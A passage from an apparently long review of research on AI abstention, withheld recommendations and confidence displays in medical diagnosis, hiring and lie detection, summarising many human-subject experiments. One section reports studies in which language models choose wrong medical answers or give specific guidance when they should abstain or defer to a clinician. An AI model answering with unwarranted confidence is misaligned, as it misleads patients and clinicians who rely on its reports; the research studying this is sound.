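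The calculations assume that a doctor who learns that the AI has withheld its answer will decide as if there were no AI. Much of the benefit can depend on this assumption. In the study of acute respiratory distress syndrome, physicians were about 10 points more accurate than the AI on the X-rays it was unsure of. If learning that the AI had abstained made them 7 points less accurate, they would lose most of that advantage.

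### Three possible diagnoses and a withheld score

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine. The clinicians treated written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath.

The condition has three common causes, which are treated differently. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with intravenous diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so every case requires three decisions. The AI gave each cause a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant that the patient probably had it. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the true causes.

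Each clinician decided nine cases, the first three without any AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's scores and 134 to see a version that replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". Before they could continue, the second group had to pass a comprehension check by choosing the answer that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

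The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose 28 of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold. Almost all were wrong, but the researchers included some correct ones (about 11%) to imitate the mistakes of a real system. The results for these 28 predictions were as follows.

| | No AI | AI shows its predictions | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
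| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who didn't | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the rows don't fit together exactly.)

Seeing the AI's wrong predictions led clinicians to choose more unnecessary treatments and miss more necessary ones. When the AI abstained instead, they chose unnecessary treatments about as often as they did without AI, but missed as many necessary ones as when they saw the wrong predictions.

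### Why abstention fixed only one kind of error

If the AI wrongly predicts pneumonia, some clinicians will give needless antibiotics, and withholding the score removes that reason to treat. If the AI misses a case of pneumonia, some clinicians will leave out the antibiotics. Withholding the score should help here too, but the clinicians acted much as if they could still see the negative prediction.

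Perhaps the clinicians took "the AI abstained" to mean "no disease", even though they had just confirmed that it did not mean this. This reading would be harmless, or even useful, for patients who don't have the disease. The clinicians' diagnoses, which they gave separately from their treatments, fit this explanation. Without AI, clinicians wrongly diagnosed 28% of the conditions that patients did not have, compared with 21% when the AI abstained, although chance could explain the difference.

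Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the displayed scores draw attention away from the missing one. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure can already explain the patient's breathlessness, and may not look as hard for pneumonia. An experiment that withheld all three scores would help to separate the two explanations, because clinicians would have no other score to distract them.

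With some systems, treating a withheld prediction as a "no" could be the opposite of the right response. Suppose a system withholds every probability between 30% and 70%. Only 8% of the patients in the researchers' wider data had COPD, so a withheld COPD score would be a reason to suspect the disease more than usual. Clinicians can't draw that conclusion unless they know the rule for withholding.

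### How much the study establishes

The evidence that abstention increases missed treatments is weaker than it looks in the table. Before collecting data, the researchers chose diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and accuracy was almost as high when the AI abstained (62%) as it was without AI (63%). It was 53% when the AI showed its predictions. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with abstention, which is consistent with the treatment results, but the increase was not statistically significant.

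The order of the cases is another problem, because everyone decided the cases without AI before the cases with it. The comparison with "no AI" is therefore also a comparison of earlier cases with later ones, and clinicians may have become hastier toward the end of a 20-minute survey. A third group that never saw the AI would have ruled this out. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this weakness, and it favours abstention, which led to far fewer unnecessary treatments and about the same number of missed treatments.

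The table also covers only the predictions that the researchers chose to withhold. On the other 107, which both groups saw, the AI was right about 91% of the time, and clinicians' accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the abstention group. Across all 135 predictions, weighted equally, accuracy comes to roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention.

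Abstention therefore produced the most accurate decisions overall, but a hospital might still have reason to worry about it. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment for respiratory failure may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. If so, the threshold for treating should be low, and a display that makes clinicians less willing to treat makes the more harmful error more likely.

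Experience with clinical decision support tools might reduce the problem. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one at work, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with abstention. Among the 78 who had, they rose only from 35% to 37%. The researchers did not test this difference for significance because the groups were too small. The survey question would also have counted tools without AI, and the clinicians who had used a tool were older and more likely to be men and physicians. Being a physician doesn't seem to explain the difference, since missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians as a whole.

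### A task in which deferral helped

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found that a similar message made people more accurate. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI had abstained on all 80 photographs, which the researchers chose so that its hidden answer was right for half. Each participant saw 20 photographs in each of four versions.

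| Accuracy | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention that the AI deferred | 58.4% | About 57% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but could not see its answer. When the screen showed the answer without mentioning the deferral, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 8.7 points and a right one raised it by only 5.1. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so seeing a correct answer changed fewer of their decisions.

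Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people realise the photograph was difficult and concentrate harder. The experiment did not measure effort, so this is a guess. The clinicians treating respiratory failure also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI), but they did not become more accurate.

The different formats may explain the different results. Each photograph came with only one question, and the AI either answered it or left it entirely to the person, as a mortgage system does when it returns "Out of Scope". The clinicians saw other scores beside the space for the withheld one, so they could attach a meaning to its absence.

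But the wildlife experiment doesn't directly test whether abstention is neutral. Even the participants who saw no message about a photograph knew that an AI was assisting with the task, so the experiment compares different messages rather than abstention with no AI. Its accuracy figures also combine missed animals with false alarms, so they could hide a shift from one error to the other. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result would hold for other images, other uses of AI or people with more expertise.

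Their system does give a more realistic picture of what an AI withholds. It abstained when its score for a photograph fell within a certain interval, without access to the true answer. In a test on about 150,000 photographs, it deferred 1,297, and its own answer would have been right for 58% of them. In the study of clinicians, only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A hospital's system would have to withhold some correct predictions to catch its mistakes, and it would still miss some mistakes. The benefit that the clinicians got from abstention is therefore probably close to the most that a real system could achieve with the same AI and message.

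### Effects on the advice that people still see

Abstention may also change how people treat the rest of an AI's advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 members of the public eight personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice on every decision. The other group saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups then got sound advice on the last two decisions.

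Among the 30% of participants who rated their financial skills highest, 38% accepted the later advice if the AI had always advised them, and 53% did if it had sometimes abstained. The other participants accepted it less often after abstentions (68% compared with 73%), but chance could explain that difference.

The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. When their own first answer was wrong, the two groups accepted the AI's advice about equally often at the start (57% and 61%). Later, acceptance fell to 41% among those who always got advice and rose slightly to 67% among those who had seen the AI abstain. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of evaluating every recommendation, but they estimate that this effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the difference.

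Accepting more advice helped these participants because the advice was never wrong. If an AI abstains on some cases but the advice it still gives contains errors, abstention could lead people to follow more of the wrong advice. The study of clinicians can't show whether this happens, because accuracy on the predictions that both groups saw was similar (81% and 83%).

### Language models that answer when they should abstain

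In the experiments on clinicians and financial decisions, the AI abstained exactly when the researchers wanted it to, but a language model might never abstain, even when it has the option.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from medical exam questions and told five models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, still chose a wrong answer 53% to 82% of the time. A prompt that stressed safety cut the average rate from about 70% to 48%. For four of the models, the prompt reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by only about a percentage point. The fifth, Grok 3, gave far fewer wrong answers but lost more accuracy on ordinary questions.

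How often a model abstains also depends on how the option to abstain is worded. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on difficult real cases from a medical journal. GPT-5.2 abstained about half the time when the option was "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Choosing any of the three would have avoided a wrong diagnosis. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found that models rarely abstained even when the researchers hid the question.

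An exam question with no right answer is an odd test of clinical judgment, because a model may pick the closest option simply because exams usually require an answer. But Handler and colleagues found the same tendency in 861 open-ended medical conversations. According to AI graders, the models gave specific guidance about 30% of the time when they should have been more cautious. The models seem to respond more to alarming symptoms than to missing information. They did worst when a question lacked important information but didn't sound urgent, answering too soon in 73% to 96% of such cases, compared with 5% to 36% when there were also signs of an emergency.

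A model that rarely abstains may also be no better than chance at choosing when to abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed important details from medical questions and asked human reviewers whether abstaining was the right response. Their percentages correspond to a sample of 49 questions. The reviewers wanted an abstention on 38, and the model abstained on five of those and on two of the other 11. The sample is tiny, and the models in the study are now old.

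Newer models differ on when to hand a case to a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) let GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 diagnose a synthetic patient, request one more fact, or defer to a clinician. It revealed each of 50 cases in four stages, giving 200 decision points. At least two of the models chose different actions at 137 of them. We can't tell which model was right to defer, because the cases are labelled with the correct diagnosis but not with when to involve a clinician.

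Giving Qwen separate "ask" and "defer" options did not make it clearly safer, though the distinction seems sensible, since a missing test result and a case that needs a specialist call for different responses. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With the extra options, it avoided 14 of the 32 errors but no longer made 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses. It also made some new correct diagnoses and some new errors, so the overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had every available fact.

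## Hiring: withheld recommendations, rank ranges and wrong advice

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,083 people played an online hiring game. The experiment compared four recommendation rules against giving no advice. Participants could look up the algorithm's rule at every decision, so unlike the clinicians who saw the message "the model defers to you", they knew why a recommendation was missing.

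### A game with split information

Each participant decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Whether an applicant was good or bad depended on the job they wanted and their personality type, from A to E. Participants saw the job but not the type, while the algorithm had only the type. Participants could also consult a chart of the whole pool, which is summarized below.

| Type | 2 Engineering applicants | 2 Sales applicants | 1 Communications applicant | Share good |
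|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | Bad | 40% |
| B | Good | Good | Bad | 80% |
| C | Good | Good | Bad | 80% |
| D | Good | Good | Good | 100% |
| E | Good | Bad | Good | 60% |

Participants earned $2.04 for taking part and another $2 if a randomly chosen one of their decisions was correct. Hiring a bad applicant therefore cost them as much as rejecting a good one, which puts the decision threshold at 50%. They got no feedback during the task.

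The job and the type are equally useful. Someone who knows only the job should hire for Engineering and Sales and reject for Communications, which is the right decision for 76% of applicants. An algorithm that has only the type can also reach 76% by rejecting type A and hiring everyone else.

That is what the Predictive rule recommends. It advises hiring whenever at least half of the applicants of that type are good.

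The Complementary rule leaves engineers out of the calculation because participants already know that every engineer is good. It recommends hiring applicants of a given type only if at least half of those in Sales and Communications are good. This changes the advice for type E. Three in five type E applicants are good, but only one in three of those outside Engineering is, so the rule recommends rejecting every type E applicant.

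The other two rules are the same but withhold the advice for types B and C. The last column of the next table gives the score of someone who combined the job and the advice perfectly.

| Rule | A | B and C | D | E | Participants' accuracy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | – | – | 69.5% | 76% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% | 84% |
| Predictive, partly withheld | Reject | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% | 92% |
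| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% | 92% |
| Complementary, partly withheld | Reject | – | Hire | Reject | 80.1% | 96% |

With the Predictive rule, people did no better than the algorithm alone. With each of the other three rules, they did better than both the algorithm alone and the participants who had no advice.

The Complementary rule did best even though it is less accurate on its own. Always following it would give 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the Predictive rule, so an employer who tested the two algorithms without human decision-makers would pick the wrong one.

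The overrides explain the difference. Participants overrode about 20% of the Predictive recommendations, and their final accuracy implies that only half of those overrides were right. They overrode 26% of the Complementary recommendations, and more than two-thirds of those overrides were right. The Complementary rule is wrong about four engineers, which participants could easily see, but it is right about all ten Sales applicants, whom participants could not judge well on their own.

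### Withholding advice the algorithm is fairly sure of

The two partly withheld rules give no advice on types B and C, where "good" has an 80% chance of being right, but do give advice on types A and E, where the algorithm's best guess is right only 60% of the time. Systems that abstain usually do almost the opposite, withholding advice when their predictions are uncertain.

This is because advice to hire matters only if the participant would otherwise have rejected the applicant. A sensible participant rejects only Communications applicants, and Communications applicants of types B and C are bad. Advice to hire types B and C could therefore only cause such a participant to hire bad applicants.

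Withholding this advice raised accuracy by 2.6 points under the Predictive rule. Under the Complementary rule it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, though that drop could be due to chance. McLaughlin and Spiess had predicted a gain under both rules in their preregistration, *An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task* (2023).

Real participants were less consistent than the sensible one. When they had no advice, the share of applicants they hired for each job roughly matched the share who were good, so they hired about 60% of the Sales applicants. Hiring all of them would be right 60% of the time, but hiring a random 60% would be right only 52%. Every Sales applicant of type B or C is good, so the advice to hire them was useful to people who would otherwise have rejected some.

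Participants could also have inferred from the missing advice that the applicant was type B or C. The chart shows that the right decision in that case is to hire for Engineering and Sales and reject for Communications, so anyone who worked this out would have made no mistakes when the advice was missing. But 376 of the 961 people who got an algorithm answered at least one question about its rule incorrectly, and the improvements over the Predictive rule appeared only among the other 585. Those 585 may simply have been more careful, so the comparison doesn't prove that better instructions would help.

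The preregistration also described an arm with ordinary abstention, in which the algorithm would withhold its advice whenever its confidence was below two-thirds. The published comparison does not include this arm. The game therefore shows that withholding advice can help, but not that low confidence is a good reason to withhold it.

### What an employer would need to know

McLaughlin and Spiess could build the Complementary rule because they knew what participants knew. Employers rarely have a chart like the one in the study, so the researchers suggest learning from the mistakes people make without the algorithm. If hiring a bad applicant is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the algorithm should recommend hiring applicants of a given type when more than half of those whom people reject are good.

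In the game, every type D applicant whom unaided participants rejected was good, so the advice for type D should be to hire. Of the type A applicants they hired, 43% were bad. That is less than half, so the cautious choice is to give no advice on type A.

This method needs data on how rejected applicants would have performed. Employers lack this data because they didn't hire those applicants, just as courts don't know what detained defendants would have done if released.

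Testing several rules on real users avoids some of these problems, but an employer can't safely combine the best parts of each. For each personality type, McLaughlin and Spiess took the recommendation from the experimental arm that was most accurate on that type. This produced the partly withheld Predictive rule, which had scored 78.8% when tested, below the Complementary rule's 81.6%. People's response to a recommendation must therefore also have depended on the rest of the rule.

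The game also gave the human unusually clear knowledge. It provided a chart proving that all engineers were good, while a real recruiter may have only a good feeling about a particular engineer.

### Showing a range of ranks

Recruiters often get a ranked list instead of a recommendation for each person. A rank can look precise even when the scores behind it are close together or unreliable. Researchers from IBM, the hiring platform Workable and Lancaster University tried to add an uncertainty estimate to such a list by giving each candidate a set of possible ranks, with a probability for each (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025, *Humble AI in the real-world*).

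Their method needs only the ability to run the scoring system:

1. Hide some of a candidate's details at random and score the candidate again. Repeat this many times to get a spread of scores.
2. Do the same for every other candidate.
3. Draw one score at random for each candidate and rank them all.
4. Repeat the draw many times and count how often each candidate takes each rank.

Suppose Ana scores 80, Ben 75 and Cleo 70. Ana's score drops to 60 when the procedure hides one well-known former employer, which it does half the time. Ben's and Cleo's scores don't change.

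| Candidate | Usual rank | Chance of 1st | Chance of 2nd | Chance of 3rd | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Ben | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 |
| Cleo | 3 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |

The expected rank is a candidate's average rank over all the draws. A recruiter with time for one interview would call Ana if they used the usual list, but Ben if they used the list ordered by expected rank.

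Nair and colleagues applied the method to 16 real job descriptions with 1,000 anonymised candidates each, assuming that a recruiter would look at 50 profiles. For the median job, the usual top 50 and the top 50 by expected rank shared only about 13 people. Two random lists of 50 would share two or three. The overlap ranged from 41 people for a pharmaceutical warehouse job to none for a business development manager.

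Nair and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual list is close to arbitrary. It shows that the choice of method matters a great deal to applicants, but not which list is better. Hiding a fact and rescoring the applicant measures how much the score depends on that fact, not whether the fact is true or relevant. If the job requires a nursing licence and Ana has one, her rank will drop sharply whenever the procedure hides the licence, and a recruiter should not hold that drop against her.

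The researchers also tested the idea on simulated candidates whose true order they knew. They added random noise to the true scores, and ranking candidates by average rank recovered the true order much better than ranking them by a single noisy score. Averaging works well there because the noisy scores are centred on the true ones. But when the system rescores a real CV with parts missing, the scores are centred on its own assessment of that CV, including its mistakes. If the system undervalues people with unusual careers, the average will probably undervalue them too.

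In the prototype, recruiters could switch on a table sorted by expected rank, with a second table of candidates whose rank was especially uncertain. The researchers showed the prototype to a focus group of 30 people, including recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers. The group was receptive, but one participant warned that a separate table could mislead recruiters into seeing the model's uncertainty as a flaw in the candidate. Lenders make a similar mistake when they refuse everyone without a credit score. Nair and colleagues suggest mixing the uncertain candidates into the main list, although this would make it less obvious whose application needs a closer look.

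Focus group members also said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews, which could limit how they use a rank range. The study did not measure hiring decisions.

### How people handle wrong advice about applicants

Experiments with CVs suggest that people often accept wrong advice that they could have caught, and an uncertainty estimate would be most valuable when they do.

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees. Participants judged from CVs whether each of 16 applicants met a list of criteria for a job as head of quality management at a car company. Half of the applicants did. Some participants also got advice from an AI or, in the first two experiments, from a human colleague. The advice was wrong for a randomly chosen quarter of the CVs.

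| Participants | Accuracy without advice | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students | 68% | 73% | 58% |
| 242 HR employees | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| 328 students, some shown heatmaps | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| 143 students, some shown heatmaps, no time limit | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| 320 students, some shown bar charts | 72% | 77% | 63% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy per CV more than right advice raised it, but it was also rarer. Overall, the HR employees were about 68% accurate both with and without advice. Following the advice every time would have made them 75% accurate.

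People found the advice about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Averaged over the five experiments, right advice prevented about 17% of the mistakes they would otherwise have made, and wrong advice spoiled about 15% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. Wrong advice had the larger effect overall because most people were right on their own, which left fewer answers for right advice to correct.

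This is disappointing, because participants had everything they needed to check the advice. The child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County were better at resisting faulty scores, but they had information from outside the tool and did the job every day.

Explanations didn't help people reject wrong advice. Some were heatmaps that shaded the words that mattered most to the AI, and others were bar charts that rated how well the applicant met each criterion. In the experiment with bar charts, people who saw wrong advice with an explanation were more confident in their decisions than people who had no advice.

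None of the five experiments included a confidence score. The researchers placed the errors at random, so a score could have helped only if they had made it lower for the wrong answers. A real system may make more errors on unusual CVs, where an uncertainty estimate has a better chance of flagging them.

Distrusting algorithms doesn't seem to protect recruiters from wrong advice either. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, gave 694 French professionals a job description and two CVs, one clearly more suitable. Participants said they trusted a human expert's recommendation more than an algorithm's. Yet when the algorithm recommended the less suitable applicant, they favoured that applicant.

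### Warning people that the system makes mistakes

A general warning is the simplest way to convey uncertainty, and it gets people to check more. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested such a warning with 93 people, most of them psychology students. Participants used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening an applicant's profile.

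One group read that similar systems had made errors and was told to verify the dashboard's assessment. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it. A third got only basic instructions. The warning about errors led to more checking, but the reminder about responsibility did not.

Kupfer and colleagues also found that people who looked at more profiles chose more of the suitable applicants. The correlations were moderate, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. They don't show that the extra checking caused the better choices, because conscientious people may both check more and choose better.

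A warning like this applies equally to all ten applicants, so it can't help people decide which profiles to check. That matters little when they have time to open every profile, but a recruiter with a thousand applicants doesn't have that time.

A more accurate AI can make people check its advice less. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs. According to a summary by Big Think, those with a better AI performed worse than those with a weaker one, spent less time on each CV and followed the recommendations blindly. Displaying high confidence for most applicants could have the same effect, though the summary describes differences in the AI's quality, not its stated confidence.

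### Managers who hired against a job test

CV experiments have a known right answer, which real hiring lacks. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied managers' overrides of a hiring algorithm at 15 firms that hired for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The algorithm used an online test to rate applicants green for high potential (48% of applicants), yellow for moderate (32%) or red for low (20%). Managers saw the colour and could hire whomever they liked.

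The colours did predict how long workers stayed. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These differences matter because half of all workers leave the job within about three months, and the first several weeks are paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one did. Across 445 managers, those who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. We would expect the opposite if managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed.

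In the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting workers who would leave sooner in order to get more productive ones. The researchers conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes.

This resembles the finding that most bail judges in one large city did worse than their risk tool, and it has similar limits. Nobody knows how long the green applicants whom managers passed over would have stayed. The comparison is also between managers, so it doesn't show that any particular exception was wrong. Finally, the data don't include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire is recorded as an exception even though the manager didn't choose to make one. Hoffman and colleagues ran several checks for this problem, but they couldn't observe the refusals directly.

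The colours did not help managers choose when to make an exception. Like a defendant's moderate risk score, a yellow rating could be based on solid evidence, such as consistently average answers, or on an odd mixture of excellent and terrible answers that the algorithm had rarely seen. A manager's interview could add much more information in the second case.

### Reports from AI interviews

Newer systems can interview applicants, which gives recruiters information that isn't in the CV. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested this on micro1, a recruitment platform that two of the researchers are affiliated with. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly divided the applicants between recruiters who saw a report on the interview and recruiters who saw only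 the CV and a score based on its keywords.

A hiring manager who did not know about the experiment was then due to interview all 140 shortlisted applicants, but 32 did not attend. If those 32 are counted as failures, 46% of the applicants recruiters chose using the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. Because the sample was small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Passing the interview also does not guarantee that someone will do the job well.

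Like the Complementary rule in the hiring game, the report seems to have helped by covering what recruiters couldn't judge for themselves. In a second experiment, about 21% of the applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their CV but got the lowest rating for it, "Not Familiar". In the platform's past data, the report improved predictions of who would pass the final interview much more for junior candidates, whose CVs contain less information, than for senior ones.

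These reports rate each skill on a four-point scale and give an overall score from 0 to 100, but they don't include uncertainty estimates for the ratings or the score. No published experiment seems to have tested whether recruiters make better decisions when an AI's assessment of each candidate includes an uncertainty estimate.

Such an estimate could be useful here, because the AI adapts its follow-up questions to each applicant and may have more evidence for some ratings than others. A rating of "Not Familiar" could follow several wrong answers or one muddled reply. An outside developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI 96% of the time about whether the applicant had shown any skill, which suggests that most of the ratings fit what applicants said. But the developer couldn't tell from the transcripts which applicants would have done better with another question.

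Recruiters can also investigate quickly, since every report links to the video and the full transcript, but at present they rarely open either. Marking the ratings that rest on little evidence would give recruiters a reason to open them, and the platform could record whether they did.

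## Confidence scores in lie detection, and learning what a score is worth

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested case-by-case confidence scores on people judging whether a stranger was lying. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, they asked 373 members of the public to read ten statements each. The statements described an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work, and half contained lies.

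Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI, shown as a position on a slider from "lie" to "truth". Positions near either end meant high confidence. Participants then gave their own answer on an identical slider. Some learned that the AI was right 54% of the time and others 89% of the time, and the researchers chose the verdicts to match these rates.

### Departures from the AI's verdict

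To score each answer, Loconte and colleagues converted both sliders to a scale from 0 (lie) to 100 (truth) and subtracted the AI's position from the participant's to get the departure. If the AI was at 5 and the participant at 30, the departure was +25, meaning that the participant rated the statement as more truthful than the AI did. A negative departure means that the participant rated it as less truthful.

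| AI's confidence | "Lie", 54% AI | "Lie", 89% AI | "Truth", 54% AI | "Truth", 89% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | +6 | +8 | +6 | +8 |
| Poorly confident | +16 | +12 | 0 | +5 |
| Moderately confident | +21 | +15 | −10 | −4 |
| Confident | +27 | +25 | −12 | −8 |
| Very confident | +40 | +26 | −23 | −15 |

Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject the AI's verdicts more as its confidence rises, especially when it accuses someone of lying. People's ratings do differ more from the AI's when it is more confident, but this is partly because of how the difference is scored. Someone who ignored the AI and left every slider at 50 would be about 5 points from an indecisive verdict and about 45 from a very confident one.

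We can recover the participants' approximate average answers by adding the departures back to the AI's positions.

| Verdict | Average answer, AI indecisive | Average answer, AI very confident | Share of these statements that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lie", 54% AI | 51 | 45 | 46% |
| "Lie", 89% AI | 53 | 31 | 11% |
| "Truth", 54% AI | 61 | 72 | 54% |
| "Truth", 89% AI | 63 | 80 | 89% |

In all four rows, participants moved toward the AI's verdict when it was more confident. They just moved less far than the AI did.

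It isn't clear that participants should have adjusted their answers to the AI's confidence at all, because the researchers assigned the confidence levels at random. A very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than an indecisive one. When the 54% accurate AI made a very confident accusation, nearly half of the people it accused were telling the truth, so an average answer of 45 is about right. The "incorrectly" in the paper's title fits the 89% accurate AI better, though participants were furthest off when that AI seemed unsure. They treated its indecisive accusations as equally likely to be right or wrong, when 89% of them were right.

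This probably explains part of their loss of accuracy. Participants with the 89% AI had an AUC of 76%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. Participants with the 54% AI had an AUC of 57%, compared with 54% for the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Expressions of doubt can help when they mark the AI's actual mistakes. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed people an AI's moves in a puzzle they could only partly see. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. They accepted only 36% when the researchers described each move precisely and added a note of doubt to the wrong ones. Doubt based on the AI's own uncertainty estimate, which was a poor guide to its errors, could do more harm than good.

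### Why accusations met more resistance

One of the two explanations Loconte and colleagues offer for their results is that people overrate their own ability to spot lies. Participants who thought they were better at it than the AI departed from its verdicts more, with a correlation of 0.34. But they gave this opinion after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

The researchers also repeated their analysis with participants' opinions of their own skill included, and the pattern of departures barely changed. Adding the opinions this way doesn't settle much, because a participant's opinion is the same for all ten statements and so could hardly explain why that participant treated some verdicts differently from others. A better test would check whether the difference between accusations and exonerations is larger among people who rate themselves highly.

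The other explanation is that people assume honesty by default and worry about accusing someone falsely. The departures partly support this. Averaging the departures for "lie" and "truth" verdicts at the same confidence level always gives a lean of between 5 and 9 points toward truth, for both AIs. So participants gave people the benefit of the doubt by roughly the same amount whatever the AI's confidence. If they had been especially resistant to confident accusations, the lean would have grown with confidence.

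A constant lean toward "truth" and a tendency to stay near the middle of the slider are therefore enough to produce the asymmetry. The lean moves participants further from the AI's assessment when that assessment is "lie" and closer to it when it is "truth". This lean might be stronger in real cases, since the people participants accused faced no consequences.

### Learning from feedback

The participants had no way to discover that the confidence levels meant nothing. Li and Steyvers (*Learning to Trust*, 2026) tested whether people can learn how informative a confidence score is if they find out each time whether the AI was right.

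The 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then named the more common colour and gave its confidence, and participants judged whether it was correct. There were actually equal numbers of each colour, so only the confidence score could help. Each participant did this 50 times, with immediate feedback each time.

The AI was right half the time in every version. In the standard version, it was usually right when its confidence was above 50%. That threshold was 75% in the overconfident version and 25% in the underconfident version. In the reversed version, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

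| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost completely for overconfidence and underconfidence, but reversal was much harder. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in the reversal version were still at 60% accuracy or below, compared with under 15% in each of the other versions.

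Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model that has two parts:

log(perceived odds that the AI is right) = trust + sensitivity × log(odds stated by the AI)

Trust raises or lowers the perceived odds at every confidence level. Sensitivity is how much those odds shift when the score changes, and it is negative for someone who thinks high confidence is a bad sign. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was.

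The estimates imply that people with the overconfident AI initially believed it whenever its confidence was above roughly 25%. By the end, they believed it only when its confidence was above about two-thirds, fairly close to the ideal threshold of 75%. People who failed to learn the reversed scores ended with a sensitivity to them of almost exactly zero. They had learned to ignore the scores, which at least stopped the scores from misleading them.

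These conditions were unusually good for learning. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who used them perfectly would have been 97% accurate. Participants also couldn't see which colour was more common, so they had no opinion of their own to defend.

People do less well in harder tasks. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people identify objects in 192 blurry images, with feedback after each one. Showing the AI's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when the AI was the best of three, but lowered them by 23% when it was the worst. The worst AI also had the least accurate confidence scores, and 192 rounds of feedback were not enough to make up for them. (The study can't separate the effect of bad scores from that of a bad AI.)

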